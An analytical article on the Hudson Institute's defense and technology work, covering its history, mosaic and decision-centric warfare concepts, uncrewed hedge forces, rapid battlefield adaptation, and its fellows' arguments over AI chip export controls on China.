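# The Hudson Institute's work on military AI and technology competition

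## The institute, its defense center and its technology fellows

The Hudson Institute is a conservative think tank in Washington, D.C., that states its purpose as "promoting American leadership". Its fellows write on defense, foreign policy, economics and technology. Its military specialists argue that the United States can no longer count on having better technology than China. They want American forces to use artificial intelligence (AI) and large numbers of uncrewed aircraft, vessels and vehicles to make better and faster decisions than an opponent can. Other Hudson fellows write about the chips that AI runs on, and do not all agree on how hard Washington should work to keep them from China. Officials have reason to read this work, partly because several of the writers are former officials. One fellow was senior director for technology on the White House's National Security Council in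 2025. Another helped run an office in the research agency of the US defense department, which took the name Department of War in September 2025. A third led work on the Navy's strategy.

### From Croton-on-Hudson to Washington

Herman Kahn, Max Singer and Oscar Ruebhausen founded the institute in July 1961 in Croton-on-Hudson, New York. Kahn was a physicist who had worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organization that advised the military on nuclear strategy. His book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) worked through how a nuclear war might go. It caused an uproar, after which he and RAND parted ways. In a sixtieth-anniversary statement, the institute described its original purpose as a better understanding of deterrence in the atomic age and the triumph of the free world over communism.

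Kahn's favorite tool was the scenario, a word he took from Hollywood. The analyst writes out a plausible chain of events, such as a crisis that escalates toward a nuclear exchange, and asks at each step what the governments involved could do and what would follow. The exercise is meant to make officials think through their choices before an emergency, whether or not they believe the scenario will happen. Hudson's defense writers still use this method, and the "hedge force" they now propose, a small force designed for one especially dangerous scenario, derives from it.

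Federal agencies provided about 90 percent of the $5.7 million in research contracts that Hudson received from its founding through fiscal year 1966, according to the General Accounting Office, the auditing arm of Congress. The customers included the Air Force and the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, now DARPA. The Office of Civil Defense, an Army office responsible for shelters and protection against nuclear fallout, accounted for $1.7 million.

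In March 1968 the auditors reported on three of those civil defense contracts, worth about $600,000 together, and found that the Office of Civil Defense had been unhappy with seven of the 11 studies it received from Hudson. The office refused to publish a study of blast shelters, whose author, in the opinion of the division director in charge, did not know the subject well enough. It sent two studies back for major revision, one because it seemed "a rehash of old, if not tired, ideas", and found the other four less useful than expected. The government paid $45,000 to $52,000 for each year of a researcher's time.

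The auditors directed their recommendations more at the agency than at Hudson. The agency's procedures called for three formal conferences with the contractor during each study, but the auditors found no record of any. Hudson's first progress report arrived when two thirds of the planned research was complete on one contract, and when three quarters was complete on another. Agency officials said they had seen no need to monitor Hudson closely because its earlier work had been very good.

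Kahn replied that speculative research needs unusual freedom and that clients should judge it by its batting average. Too high an average, he said, might mean the work was not adventurous enough. Four of the 11 studies had been judged acceptable. Kahn had a point, since a study that confirms what an agency already believes is worth little, but his defence does not answer the several complaints that the studies contained nothing new. The audit covered three contracts and relied on the opinions of one client, so it is not enough to judge Hudson's early work as a whole. It does show how hard it is for a sponsor to tell a bold study from a weak one, and the Pentagon still buys studies of this kind from Hudson's staff.

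Funding for military research then shrank, and Hudson turned to education, the economy and social policy, according to the institute's *History & Values*. Kahn died in 1983, and the institute moved to Indianapolis the next year. On June 1, 2004, it moved to Washington to concentrate again on foreign policy and national security.

China became the center of that work. On March 30, 2023, Hudson gave an award to Tsai Ing-wen, then president of Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. China's foreign ministry responded by sanctioning the institute, board chair Sarah May Stern and president John Walters. Because Hudson's hosting of Tsai provoked the sanctions, they are poor evidence of what its research on weapons or chips has achieved.

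### The Center for Defense Concepts and Technology

Most of Hudson's writing on military AI comes from a small group, the Center for Defense Concepts and Technology. The center opened on July 20, 2020, according to *Mercury's CTO Dr. William Conley Selected as Advisor* (2020), a press release from Mercury Systems, a defense electronics company whose chief technology officer had joined the center's advisory board. In September 2026 the Hudson Institute listed seven people at the center, including a nonresident fellow.

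The Hudson Institute's *Hudson Launches New Center for Defense Concepts and Technology* describes the center's task as connecting strategy with new "operational concepts", the military's term for ideas about how forces would fight. The center then works out which weapons and systems those concepts need and what resources they would take. According to the announcement, chemistry, physics and materials science supplied the military capabilities of the twentieth century, and the center expected tools for gathering and exploiting information to be the basis of military superiority in the twenty-first.

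That claim rests on a contrast between two ways of winning. In a war of attrition, each side tries to destroy so much of the other's force that it gives up or cannot go on. In maneuver warfare, a commander tries to leave the enemy with only bad choices. Bryan Clark, the center's director, explained the preference for maneuver to Federal News Network soon after the launch. His example of attrition was the 1991 war against Iraq, when American forces destroyed Iraqi tanks until Iraq surrendered. Clark argued that China and Russia want quick gains at low cost, like Russia's in Crimea, rather than a fight to the last soldier, and that a force able to deny them an easy win may persuade them to leave things as they are.

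Clark applied the argument to the aircraft carrier. For decades the United States has sent a carrier group to the Persian Gulf when it wanted to restrain Iran. Iran now has missiles that can reach the carrier, and in Clark's view a picture of it on fire would damage American standing even if it stayed afloat. He suggested using smaller ships working with uncrewed vehicles, which might deter Iran at lower cost.

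His interviewer, Tom Temin, pointed out that drones and AI are cheap and that almost anyone can get them. Clark conceded this and said he expected rivals to have the same technology, which is why the center studies operational concepts as well as machines. In his view, the American advantage would have to come from using the technology more cleverly and from well-trained people used to operating far from home.

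The war in Ukraine fits half of this argument. Russia tried for a quick win in February 2022, but when that failed it fought on for years in the kind of war Clark had thought it wanted to avoid. By August 2026 other Hudson fellows were writing about an American "munitions crisis", and such a shortage is a problem of attrition. Good decisions may prevent or shorten a war, but a force also needs enough ammunition in case they do neither.

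The center is interested in information mainly for its role in command and control, meaning the people, procedures and software that commanders use to decide what their forces do and to direct them. If a drone spots a missile launcher, someone has to confirm what it is, check that no friendly troops are nearby, choose among the ships and aircraft that could hit it, send the order and find out whether the strike worked. Each step takes time, and most depend on a radio or satellite link that an enemy can jam. Software can shorten the process, for instance by proposing which unit should strike which target. Jamming and decoys can disrupt the same process on the enemy's side, as can making so many movements at once that enemy commanders cannot tell which ones matter.

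Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a task without a person directing each step. It is a matter of degree, and it applies to particular tasks more than to whole machines. A drone may fly itself to an area and search it, yet wait for a human order before it fires. Autonomy does not require AI. A simple naval mine, for example, explodes on contact without a human order. AI adds the ability to handle tasks that are hard to reduce to fixed rules, such as recognizing a camouflaged vehicle. Autonomy matters for command and control because a remotely steered drone is useless if the enemy cuts its radio link, while a drone with enough autonomy can carry on with its last orders.

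Clark's background is in submarines, which spend long periods out of contact with headquarters. According to Hudson Institute's profile *Bryan Clark*, he served aboard them as an enlisted sailor and an officer, and he retired from the Navy in 2008. From 2004 to 2011 he worked on the Navy's headquarters staff, where he led studies and specialized in modeling and simulation. He then became special assistant to the chief of naval operations, the Navy's senior officer, and led the development of Navy strategy.

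From 2013 to 2019, Clark worked at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, another Washington think tank. He led studies of new technology and future warfare there for DARPA, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's in-house office for long-range comparisons of military power. Many of the Hudson center's arguments date from that period, and the center has worked with some of the same clients. Its first projects included a fleet study with the Office of the Secretary of Defense and a study for DARPA on "Mosaic Warfare", which would replace a few large, expensive platforms with many smaller ones that commanders can combine in different ways.

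Dan Patt, a senior fellow at the center, had launched the Mosaic Warfare initiative while working at DARPA. He is an aerospace engineer by training and has worked in both government and business, according to Hudson Institute's profile *Dan Patt*. At DARPA he was deputy director of the Strategic Technology Office, where his work included command and control, communications and electronic warfare. He also cofounded and ran Vecna Robotics, which makes warehouse robots. His business experience shows in his interest in how quickly an organization can change its software, a theme of the center's recent reports. The young center was studying, for DARPA, an idea that one of its own fellows had started there, which gave it unusual knowledge of the subject but also made it less detached. Patt still advises on strategy at STR, a national security technology company, and supports a private equity firm's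 investments in automation.

Timothy Walton, the third of the original members and now also a senior fellow, works on defense strategy and missile defense and has recently written about Japan's armed forces. His work directs the center's attention to bases, supplies and allies, which are easy to neglect in a theory about decisions.

### The fellows who write on technology and China

Hudson's work on AI chips comes from people outside the center, and the best connected of them is David Feith. He wrote for *The Wall Street Journal*, including four years in Hong Kong, before he joined the State Department in the first Trump administration and rose to deputy assistant secretary for East Asian and Pacific affairs. Hudson Institute's profile *David Feith* lists his specialties as US-China relations and technology policy, including AI and export controls. At the start of the second Trump term he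 became senior director for technology on the National Security Council, the president's staff for foreign and defense policy. The Wire China's *David Feith on Trump 1.0 vs. Trump 2.0 and China* (2026) reports that the administration quickly fired him and several colleagues. Hudson Institute's *Hudson Welcomes David Feith, Michael Solon, and Nathan Simington to Research Staff* announces his appointment as a senior fellow but does not mention the dismissal. His role in making chip policy and his dismissal are both relevant when reading his work on the subject.

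Michael Sobolik and Jason Hsu, a former member of Taiwan's legislature, are also senior fellows. William Chou, a senior fellow and deputy director of the Japan Chair, Hudson's program on Japan, approaches technology through trade and the U.S.-Japan alliance. All four were on Hudson's September 2026 staff list. The list did not include Nury Turkel, a Uyghur American lawyer and former senior fellow, or Mike Pompeo, the former secretary of state, who had joined Hudson in 2021.

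These fellows argue about access to compute, the processing power developers need to train and run AI models. For the largest models, it comes from thousands of specialized chips working together in data centers. A company can buy the chips and build its own data center, or rent time on someone else's chips, possibly in another country.

An export control is a government rule that forbids certain sales abroad or requires a license for them. The Commerce Department writes the rules for AI chips. It defines the controlled chips by technical measures, such as processing power, and specifies which countries or companies the rule covers. A seller whose chip meets the definition must apply for a license before shipping it and must tell the government who the customer is. Officials can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions, so the same rule can be anything from an effective ban to a paperwork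 requirement, depending on how many applications they approve.

Such rules also have loopholes. A manufacturer can design a chip that falls just under the limit, a smuggler can buy chips in a third country and send them on, and a Chinese company can rent computing power abroad without importing any chips. In November 2026 the Commerce Department announced new controls that address this kind of remote access. In *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test*, Elizabeth Dent (2026) of the Washington Institute for Near East Policy called them the most serious effort to close the loopholes but warned that significant ones remain.

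## How the center would use AI and autonomy in war

Clark and his colleagues at the center first focused on how commanders make decisions, then on the forces they would command. By 2026, they were arguing that the speed at which those forces can change matters most.

### Decision-centric warfare

Decision-centric warfare seeks to win by giving one's own commanders more options and letting them decide faster, while making the enemy commanders' decisions harder. Clark, Patt and Schramm (2020) developed a detailed version in *Mosaic Warfare*, written at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments and sponsored by DARPA. They object that American military power is concentrated in a few large formations, such as a carrier strike group or an Army brigade. The ships and aircraft in these formations each do many jobs, so they are expensive and scarce, and other units have to protect them.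 An enemy can find such a formation and guess what it will do.

Clark and his coauthors would break up packages like the destroyer, which carries its own radar, command center and missiles. In a mosaic force, a drone might carry the sensor and an uncrewed boat the missile, with the commander on a ship nearby. If the enemy sinks the boat, the drone can work with another boat. The military calls the sequence from finding a target to hitting it a kill chain, and a mosaic force can build many different kill chains from the same units. A 2021 symposium paper for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS) calls the result an "optionality advantage," meaning that the side with more possible courses of action is more likely to leave its opponent with no good reply.

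No human staff could sort through all those combinations, so the authors propose human command with machine control. The commander types in a task order stating what to do, where, when and at what risk, along with an estimate of the enemy's strength. Software checks which units it can reach, and the commander decides which of those it may use. The units then bid for the task, much as a ride-sharing app finds the driver who is closest and has the right car. The software combines the bids into plans, tests them in simulation and shows the commander the results. A commander who dislikes all the plans changes the order and runs the software again.

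The older idea of Network-Centric Warfare also relied on data links, but it depended on a central commander who could see the whole theater and talk to every unit. Clark and colleagues expect jamming to make that impossible. When links fail, the software they propose would divide the force into cells, each under a commander who can still reach the units in it. Very junior leaders with hardly any staff could end up commanding a mix of aircraft, boats and troops.

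### Three wargames

The authors tested the idea in three wargames set in about 2035. In one, American forces helped the government of the Democratic Republic of Congo against a foreign-backed attack. In another, they faced a regional power attacking US allies. The last and hardest was an assault on a network of radars and missiles in Tanzania and Kenya, part of a larger war across the Indian Ocean.

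Each game had two American teams with forces of roughly equal overall capability. The traditional team used the force the Pentagon then planned to have and drew up its operations by hand. The mosaic team had a command cell, three planning cells and a simplified version of the control software, which offered three plans per turn. Each turn represented two to six hours of fighting.

In the East African game, both teams planned rapid attacks in many places at once, but only the mosaic team managed to carry them out. It spread its forces thinly at first and accepted losses, then massed against the main missile sites, then spread out again. The traditional team tried the same approach but lost too many of its few expensive units and switched to one attack at a time. It took so long to plan its fifth turn that it had no time for a sixth. The mosaic team lost more units, but their total cost was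 less than a third of that of the traditional team's losses.

The enemy in these games followed a script, which the organizers sometimes adjusted, so the games could not test the half of the theory that concerns confusing enemy commanders. The authors admit this and call for games with a live opponent. They measured complexity by counting the possible kill chains in each force package and taking the natural logarithm. A package with three sensors, two command posts and four weapons, any of which can work together, has 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 kill chains and a score of about 3.2. A package with ten sensors, five command posts and twelve weapons has 600 kill chains and a score of about 6.4. Splitting a force into more pieces raises the score almost automatically, whether or not it would affect an enemy.

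The mosaic team also had more people, which may have helped it plan more attacks. Its players accepted most of the software's plans "without significant question or analysis", in the paper's words, partly because the software represented the units so simply. Players who rejected a plan could not write their own. They also relied on the single score the software gave each plan, although it was not a true measure of the force's capability. The paper was meant to show that commanders can come to trust such a system, but the behavior it describes looks at least as much like automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine because it is a machine, as like trust.

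In the third game, the traditional team narrowed the gap in the number of simultaneous actions, largely because returning players let subordinate units act more on their own. Any force can therefore gain some of the mosaic advantage by delegating, without new drones or software.

The games also assumed that engineers had solved the problems of logistics, communications, AI control and autonomous systems. The assumption about AI is less bold than it was in 2020. Steckler (2026) writes in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that AI-enabled command and control and cheap semi-autonomous drones are already reshaping battlefields in Ukraine and the Middle East. The same can't be said of the assumption about logistics. The scenarios lasted less than a month and covered no more than 300 nautical miles, so most units could carry what they needed.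 The wargames are decent evidence that software can help a staff plan more attacks in less time, but weak evidence that a mosaic force would beat a thinking enemy.

At Hudson, Clark, Patt and Walton developed the command side of the idea in *Implementing Decision-Centric Warfare* (2021). They applied it to "gray-zone" pressure, the use of force or threats below the level that would start a war, for which they think American forces are poorly prepared. The follow-up, *Advancing Decision-Centric Warfare*, argues that units also need different radio signals, sensors, warheads and jamming software for different missions, and that the Pentagon's centralized purchasing cannot supply that variety in quantity.

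### Hedge forces

*Unalone and Unafraid* (2023), by Patt and Clark, is mainly about quantity. A small fleet of drones cannot serve in several kill chains at once or last through a long war. To afford a large fleet, the Navy would have to buy uncrewed vessels that do only a few things and can barely defend themselves. These vessels are of little use alone, so they have to work with other units, but the services have long been bad at making their equipment work together.

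Patt and Clark propose "mission integration", which means changing tactics to suit existing machines, whereas the Pentagon usually orders new machines to fit its old tactics. Patt and Clark point to factories and distribution businesses, where the quickest way to bring in robots is to rearrange the work around them. A navy using this approach might have cheap drone boats listen for submarines and send a patrol aircraft only when one detected something, instead of waiting years for a drone that could replace the aircraft. Crewed ships and other big investments would still go through the Pentagon's slower process.

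In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a program to field uncrewed systems quickly. Clark (2023) told a House subcommittee that officials had said little about the program except that it would deliver thousands of these systems. Planners designing a hedge force instead start with a scenario and work out what it would require.

The center's usual example is a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. China would fight close to home, with missiles and aircraft based on its own territory. Pompeo and Clark point out that it also lacks America's commitments elsewhere. American ships and aircraft might be 500 miles away or more, and they would have to find the invasion force, pick targets and hit them, possibly with very little notice. Clark and Patt argue that China has many ways to break the long kill chains this requires.

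The hedge would be a force of drone boats, undersea vehicles and loitering munitions, which are armed drones that can circle an area before striking. In a Hudson analysis described by The Watch, a military journal, this force would fight the enemy until the main fleet could arrive, since the fleet might be busy with another large war when the fighting starts. Because the machines carry no crew, commanders can send them where they would hesitate to send a destroyer.

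If the Pentagon redesigned the whole military to stop an invasion of Taiwan, it would have to give up troop formations, amphibious ships and aircraft that matter less there but are essential elsewhere. According to the Hudson Institute's *Hedging Bets* (2024), a hedge force would let the Pentagon keep more of them while reducing American losses and raising the risk for China.

Clark and Patt (2024) suggest other hedges, against Russian submarines off the East Coast and against missiles and drones in the Middle East. They concede that this approach departs from decades of Pentagon planning, which has favored standard forces for their efficiency. Clark (2025), in *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, makes the same case for the Navy, which is short of ships, ready crews and recruits. The Navy has since written its own Hedge Strategy. Walton and Patt, in *Flipping the Script* (2026), apply the redesign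 to the Air Force, using modeled scenarios and a parallel study of aerial refueling.

A hedge still costs money that the Navy could spend on something else. *What Can Trump's Budget Buy the Navy?* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, treats hedge forces as a source of cost-effective combat power. It also lists them as one of six competing uses of Navy money, along with ships, munitions, readiness, nuclear deterrence and shipyards, and warns that prioritizing any one could leave less for the others.

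The word "hedge" has meanwhile begun to cover so many things that it is little help in deciding what to buy. Admiral Daryl Caudle, who became the Navy's senior officer in 2025, has described the Navy SEALs, the ballistic missile force and America's allies as hedges.

A more serious problem is that a hedge force depends on a prediction of what the enemy will do. If China blockaded Taiwan and never tried to land, a force built to sink landing ships would be in the wrong place with the wrong weapons. Walton himself criticized such narrow solutions in a slide presentation, because they rest on many assumptions and may not work. The center can answer that small uncrewed units are easier to rearrange than a destroyer, but the strength of that answer depends on how quickly the military can change them.

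### Adaptation in Contact

In *The Quick and the Dead*, published in March 2026, Clark, Crone and Patt centrally argue that a force that adapts faster over repeated engagements can decisively defeat one with better weapons, and they say their report demonstrates this analytically. In their method, called Adaptation in Contact, engineers and operators use data from fighting and intelligence collection to change software, tactics or equipment. Once validated, the changes go back to the force before the enemy has adjusted to the last ones.

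The center's main example is Ukraine's campaign in the Black Sea. Teams of operators and engineers kept changing the hulls, payloads and autonomy of their drone boats, using data from each attack. No single version was decisive on its own, but the Russians could not keep up with the changes. A small Ukrainian force kept the Russian fleet out of open water and destroyed ships inside defended ports.

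Speed might matter more than quality, as an invented example shows. Suppose an old drone reaches its target 20 percent of the time. One side can field a modest improvement every eight weeks, each of which raises the rate to 60 percent. The other side has an excellent drone that reaches its target 80 percent of the time, but it needs 24 weeks to field the next one. Each side's enemy finds a countermeasure after six weeks, and the rate drops back to 20 percent. The fast side has six good weeks in every eight and averages 50 percent, while the slow side has six in every 24 and averages 35 percent.

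The result depends on how long the war lasts and how quickly the enemy adapts. If the war ends after four weeks, the enemy never finds either countermeasure, and the excellent drone does better, at 80 percent to 60 percent. If the enemy learns to respond in two weeks, the fast side's average falls to 30 percent and it loses most of its lead.

This is a change from *Mosaic Warfare*, in which much of the advantage came from deciding faster during a battle. Clark and colleagues now write that Adaptation in Contact does not rely on faster decisions. A brilliant decision helps only the unit that made it, and only once, and an enemy countermeasure can undo it. The lasting advantage is an organization's ability to keep producing new changes. They compare this with nineteenth-century Europe, where every major power had railroads and telegraphs but only Prussia organized itself to exploit them in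 war.

The center blames three barriers for the slowness of the American loop: the separation between those who fight and those who equip them, the separation between military operations and intelligence, and a budget process built on predicted needs. If a new Russian or Chinese jammer started bringing down American drones, the recording of its signal might be classified, and the review would take weeks. The engineers who could write a fix would work for an office with other priorities, and moving money to them would take months. If the fix needed a new program, the approvals would take years. Steckler counts eight bottlenecks for autonomous drones, so the Pentagon might still be slow even if it removed the center's three.

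The center's solution is "digital rails," which consist of pipelines that bring raw operational data to engineers, simulations for testing changes, and secure channels that can send an approved update to the front within hours. Each mission would have its own loop running at its own pace, rather than being part of one big system, so that jamming software, for example, would not have to wait for ship design.

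Clark expects much of this to come from commercial software and video games, as he explained in *Adaptation as Advantage in Modern Warfare*, a 2026 From the Crow's Nest podcast episode about a study the center had worked on with DARPA. He conceded that if the military depends on commercial data centers, an enemy may regard them as legitimate targets. He wants a "bright line" between civilian and military use so that people in ordinary companies do not unknowingly support military operations.

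### From Ukraine to Taiwan

Hoagland (2026), in *I Saw Ukraine's Rapid Adaptation Cycle in Action*, describes a system in which the daily need to survive drove people to learn quickly. American forces in peacetime have neither that pressure nor the stream of data that comes with it. Clark argues that they can still learn from contact short of combat. When Chinese ships or aircraft harass China's neighbors, American forces can watch how the Chinese operate, try something new and record the response.

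That helps, but Clark also suggests using such encounters to mislead China by showing it tactics that American forces would never use in a war. China can do the same, in which case the loop will be learning from bad data and neither side will know which of its lessons were real until the fighting begins.

Clark's own account of recent wars also casts doubt on decisive victory through adaptation. On From the Crow's Nest he said the war in Ukraine is stalemated partly because the Russians now adapt too. He also said that Iran could still close the Strait of Hormuz after American forces had hit thousands of targets there, and that widely available technology makes decisive results hard to get. But in the report, whoever builds the rails first gains a "potentially insurmountable advantage." The wars he cites support the smaller claim that a weaker side that adapts can stop a stronger one from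 winning, which might be enough for Taiwan's defenders.

China will be learning as well. The retired Australian general Mick Ryan wrote *Adaptation War* (2025) for the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a technology policy group. It deals with adversaries that also learn and adapt, and quotes a US intelligence assessment that cooperation among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea is growing faster. Drones also do not necessarily favor the defender. In *The Art of Swarming*, Jensen (2026) argues that swarms can restore the offense if a clear operational concept guides them. Jensen is writing about American attacks, but an invading army could use the same ideas.

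The length of a war may matter most, because the side that learns faster has a chance to pull ahead in a long one. Clark thinks a war over Taiwan could last a long time if the Taiwanese chose to keep fighting. In the first weeks, though, both sides would fight mostly with what they had on hand. Ukraine can bring in parts and weapons overland from friendly neighbors, but Taiwan is an island, and under blockade it could receive new software more easily than new hulls or engines. The case for adaptation therefore depends on having a hedge force already in place with plenty of ammunition.

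### Testing, jamming and human control

Updates that reach the front in hours must also be tested in hours. Clark wants to move much of the Pentagon's testing into simulation and to fit deployed units with instruments so that they become part of the test program. Otherwise, he says, a new idea will have to wait until someone can try it on a range. Simulation is good at catching software that crashes or breaks a known rule, but much worse at catching mistakes about things the simulation's designers did not know. In *Mosaic Warfare*, Clark and colleagues noted that engineers have little data on enemy air defense radars and may have to train AI on imitations of them. An update that fails against the real radar would still pass in a simulator built from the same imitations.

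A channel that can improve a thousand drones overnight can also break them just as quickly if someone makes an error or an enemy gains access. The center's preference for many separate loops would limit the damage, since a bad update for drone boats would not reach the aircraft, though it would still affect the boats. It would be sensible to test each update according to the harm a mistake could do. A new radio setting could go out in an afternoon, while a change to how a weapon recognizes its targets should take longer, even in a war.

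Jamming is a problem for both of the center's main ideas. The mosaic software can work with weak links, but the wargames assumed that at least one unit in a force could occasionally hear from its commander and pass messages on. Units out of contact would predict where friendly units were and what they were doing, and a wrong prediction could lead them to fire on their own side. Jamming is a bigger problem for Adaptation in Contact, which needs data to get out of the fight and updates to get back in. A new jammer may prevent the units that could learn the most about it from reporting it.

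American forces can fall back on older methods, and they have shown that they can adapt without digital rails. When the Houthis in Yemen began attacking ships in the Red Sea, the Americans first used up many expensive missiles against them. Over time, Clark said, they found ways to use jamming, guns and cheaper defenses. He considers this a success that came too slowly. Since the forces learned from fighting under the existing system, the rails have to be judged by how much time they would save.

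*Mosaic Warfare* keeps a human commander in charge of the plan. The commander sets the tasks and chooses among the software's proposals, which the authors distinguish from a more general AI that would set its own tasks and approve its own plan. A commander can, however, approve a plan containing dozens of strikes without approving each target. The authors also expect the software to send out the orders itself once users trust it, and they want units to carry on when nobody can supervise them.

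The center acknowledges that unreliable AI is hard to spot. People cannot easily trace a machine learning model's predictions back to the data, so the center wants the software to explain each plan, for instance with a diagram of the movements and kill chains. The center would use the software only for advice at first. An explanation would help a commander notice a plan that made no sense, though a clear diagram can also make a bad plan look convincing.

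The executive summary of *The Quick and the Dead* requires that changes be validated, but it does not discuss human control of weapons, and Clark did not raise the subject in the podcast interview. Fast updates make human control harder. A lawyer or commander approves a weapon based on how it behaves that day. If its targeting software changes twice in the following week, someone has to decide whether the approval still holds, and those decisions have to keep pace with the updates.

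## What Hudson's fellows argue about AI chips and China

Clark expects America's rivals to have much the same technology, so the center looks for an advantage in how forces use it. Hudson's technology fellows ask whether Washington can keep China short of the computing power behind the most capable AI models, and how much that would help.

### The rules since 2025

The Commerce Department rates AI chips mainly by "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. A data center chip that scores 4,800 or more needs an export license for China. Nvidia, the American company that leads the market, designed the H20 for Chinese customers with a score of 2,368, about half the limit. Its H200 scores 15,832, nearly seven times as much. The two chips are much closer in memory speed, with the H20 reading 4.0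 terabytes per second and the H200 reading 4.8. Memory speed matters most for running a finished model, so the H200's main advantage is in training new ones.

Feith (2026) recounts how the policy shifted in *AI and the American Dream*, his Senate testimony of June 11. The Trump administration blocked H20 sales to China in April 2025, allowed them again in July and approved H200 sales in December. In January 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule that H200 applications would be judged case by case instead of presumptively refused. The rule also capped a chip's sales to China at half its American sales and required independent testing in the United States. By April, China had received no H200s.

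The new controls on remote access took effect on November 19, 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, they apply to data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. In early December, Congress was considering stricter chip controls as part of the annual defense bill, and *The Washington Sun* reported that lawmakers were seeking President Trump's approval.

### The case for strict controls

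Feith argues that compute is likely to decide the AI competition, because developers with more of it can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users. China has excellent engineers and plenty of energy, but its chips are worse and it makes far fewer of them. He cites an estimate that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as those of Huawei, China's leading chip designer, and that the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that American production in 2026 will be equivalent to 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, while Huawei's will be equivalent to between 62,000 and 160,000. Executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have described access to advanced chips as their main constraint.

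The production figures understate China's compute, since Chinese companies also use foreign chips. Feith cites another estimate that smugglers brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million of Nvidia's older H100 chips through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all China's compute. Feith takes the smuggling as a sign that the controls are hurting China, which is reasonable, since companies have little reason to smuggle chips they can easily buy or make. But if smuggling supplies a third of China's compute, the controls are also being evaded on a large scale.

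Feith blames Washington for other gaps in the export controls. The Biden administration had made its limits on Chinese companies' overseas purchases part of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which set conditions for chip exports to most of the world. The Trump administration stopped enforcing that rule in May 2025 without formally replacing it. A company in China still could not buy Blackwells, Nvidia's most advanced chips at the time, but its subsidiary in Malaysia apparently could. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security did not announce that such sales needed a license until May 31, 2026.

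The government also maintains an Entity List of foreign organizations that American companies may not supply without permission. In 2025 the Commerce Department extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed organization, but the administration shelved the change after Beijing threatened to retaliate. Feith told the senators that new listings in 2026 were on course to be the fewest in a decade.

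He asked them to pass a package of bills, most of which address a particular way around the controls:

| Source of Chinese capability | Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Direct chip sales | AI Overwatch Act | Write limits on the most capable chips into law, require notice and certification to Congress before sensitive licenses, and speed up exports to allies |
| Chipmaking machines | MATCH Act | Press Japan and the Netherlands to match American controls, with US restrictions on their machines if necessary |
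| Rented compute | Remote Access Security Act | Extend export-control law to cloud services |
| Smuggling | Chip Security Act | Require chipmakers to add technical measures that detect and prevent diversion |
| Copied models | Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Identify foreign actors that extract capabilities from closed American models and warn the models' owners |

The Chip EQUIP Act would keep machines from "foreign entities of concern" out of subsidized American chip factories. The bill on copied models deals with distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model huge numbers of questions and trains a rival model on the answers.

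Feith thinks chipmaking machines may matter most, because China can use them to make chips for years, while a finished chip provides only the compute it has today. His best evidence that controls work is the restriction on extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment, which prints the finest circuits. The United States and the Netherlands have kept China from buying this equipment since 2019, and Feith credits this with helping to keep Chinese factories from making the most advanced chips at scale.

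Critics say that controls push China to develop its own industry. Feith replies that China came to dominate batteries, solar panels and drones without comparable American controls, and that selling it more technology would subsidize its efforts. This is convincing for chipmaking machines but less so for finished chips, because a Chinese lab that can buy from Nvidia has less reason to buy from Huawei or adapt its software to Huawei's chips. Feith suggests that some officials in Beijing may be keeping Nvidia's H200 out for that reason.

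He answers several other objections but does not address Chinese retaliation, even though the threat of it had already defeated a rule he supported. China controls much of the supply of several minerals that chipmakers need, so it could make a ban on chip sales expensive, and Congress could not prevent that.

Michael Sobolik's *We Should Starve Adversaries of AI Compute* defends the AI Overwatch Act against Neil Chilson's argument in *The Wall Street Journal* that the bill would make American companies less competitive and could make the United States lose the AI race. Sobolik replies that Chilson ignores the trade-off between security and business with an adversary. He adds that the controls do not seem to be hurting Nvidia much, since its chief executive, Jensen Huang, boasted in February that demand for computing was growing exponentially. This is a good answer to the claim of immediate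 harm, but it does not settle whether Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia will eventually produce a strong competitor.

### Do the chips help China's military?

Sobolik's article appeared under a line saying that China had already used American chips for military training. The most specific case in Feith's testimony involves Super Micro, an American server maker. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged one of its cofounders over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia. Reuters reported that the company's buyers included two Chinese universities close to the People's Liberation Army, both already on the Entity List.

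This is good evidence that institutions with military ties can get American chips, but not of how they used them, because a university that does weapons research also has chemists and linguists who want servers. Feith's examples of AI in combat are Israel's strikes on individual Iranian commanders and Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bombers, but he does not show that either depended on large numbers of advanced chips.

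National limits on chips are also a poor way to keep them from a single army laboratory, which may need only a few hundred. A smuggler can supply that many even if the controls stop most other shipments. Developers of the largest models are much easier to slow down because they need tens of thousands of chips or more, so the stronger military argument for controls concerns those models. Feith calls Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, a warning of how powerful AI could become in cyber operations, and he expects similar shocks in biology. If whoever has the most compute gets such abilities first, a delay of even a year could matter to both countries' armed forces.

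### Hsu's case against relying on chips

In the March 2026 article *Trump's H200 Chip Shift Exposes the Real Battleground in the AI Race*, Hsu calls the H200 decision sensible. He argues that denying China a particular chip now causes a short delay but no longer decides the long-term outcome. He does not think the controls have failed or that China has overtaken the United States.

Hsu distinguishes between training a model and deploying it in factories, government offices and military units. He argues that AI changes economies and power through deployment, which can run on weaker chips as long as there are enough of them. China's obstacle in deployment is the slow and expensive work of building data centers, supplying them with electricity and cooling, and fitting AI into organizations.

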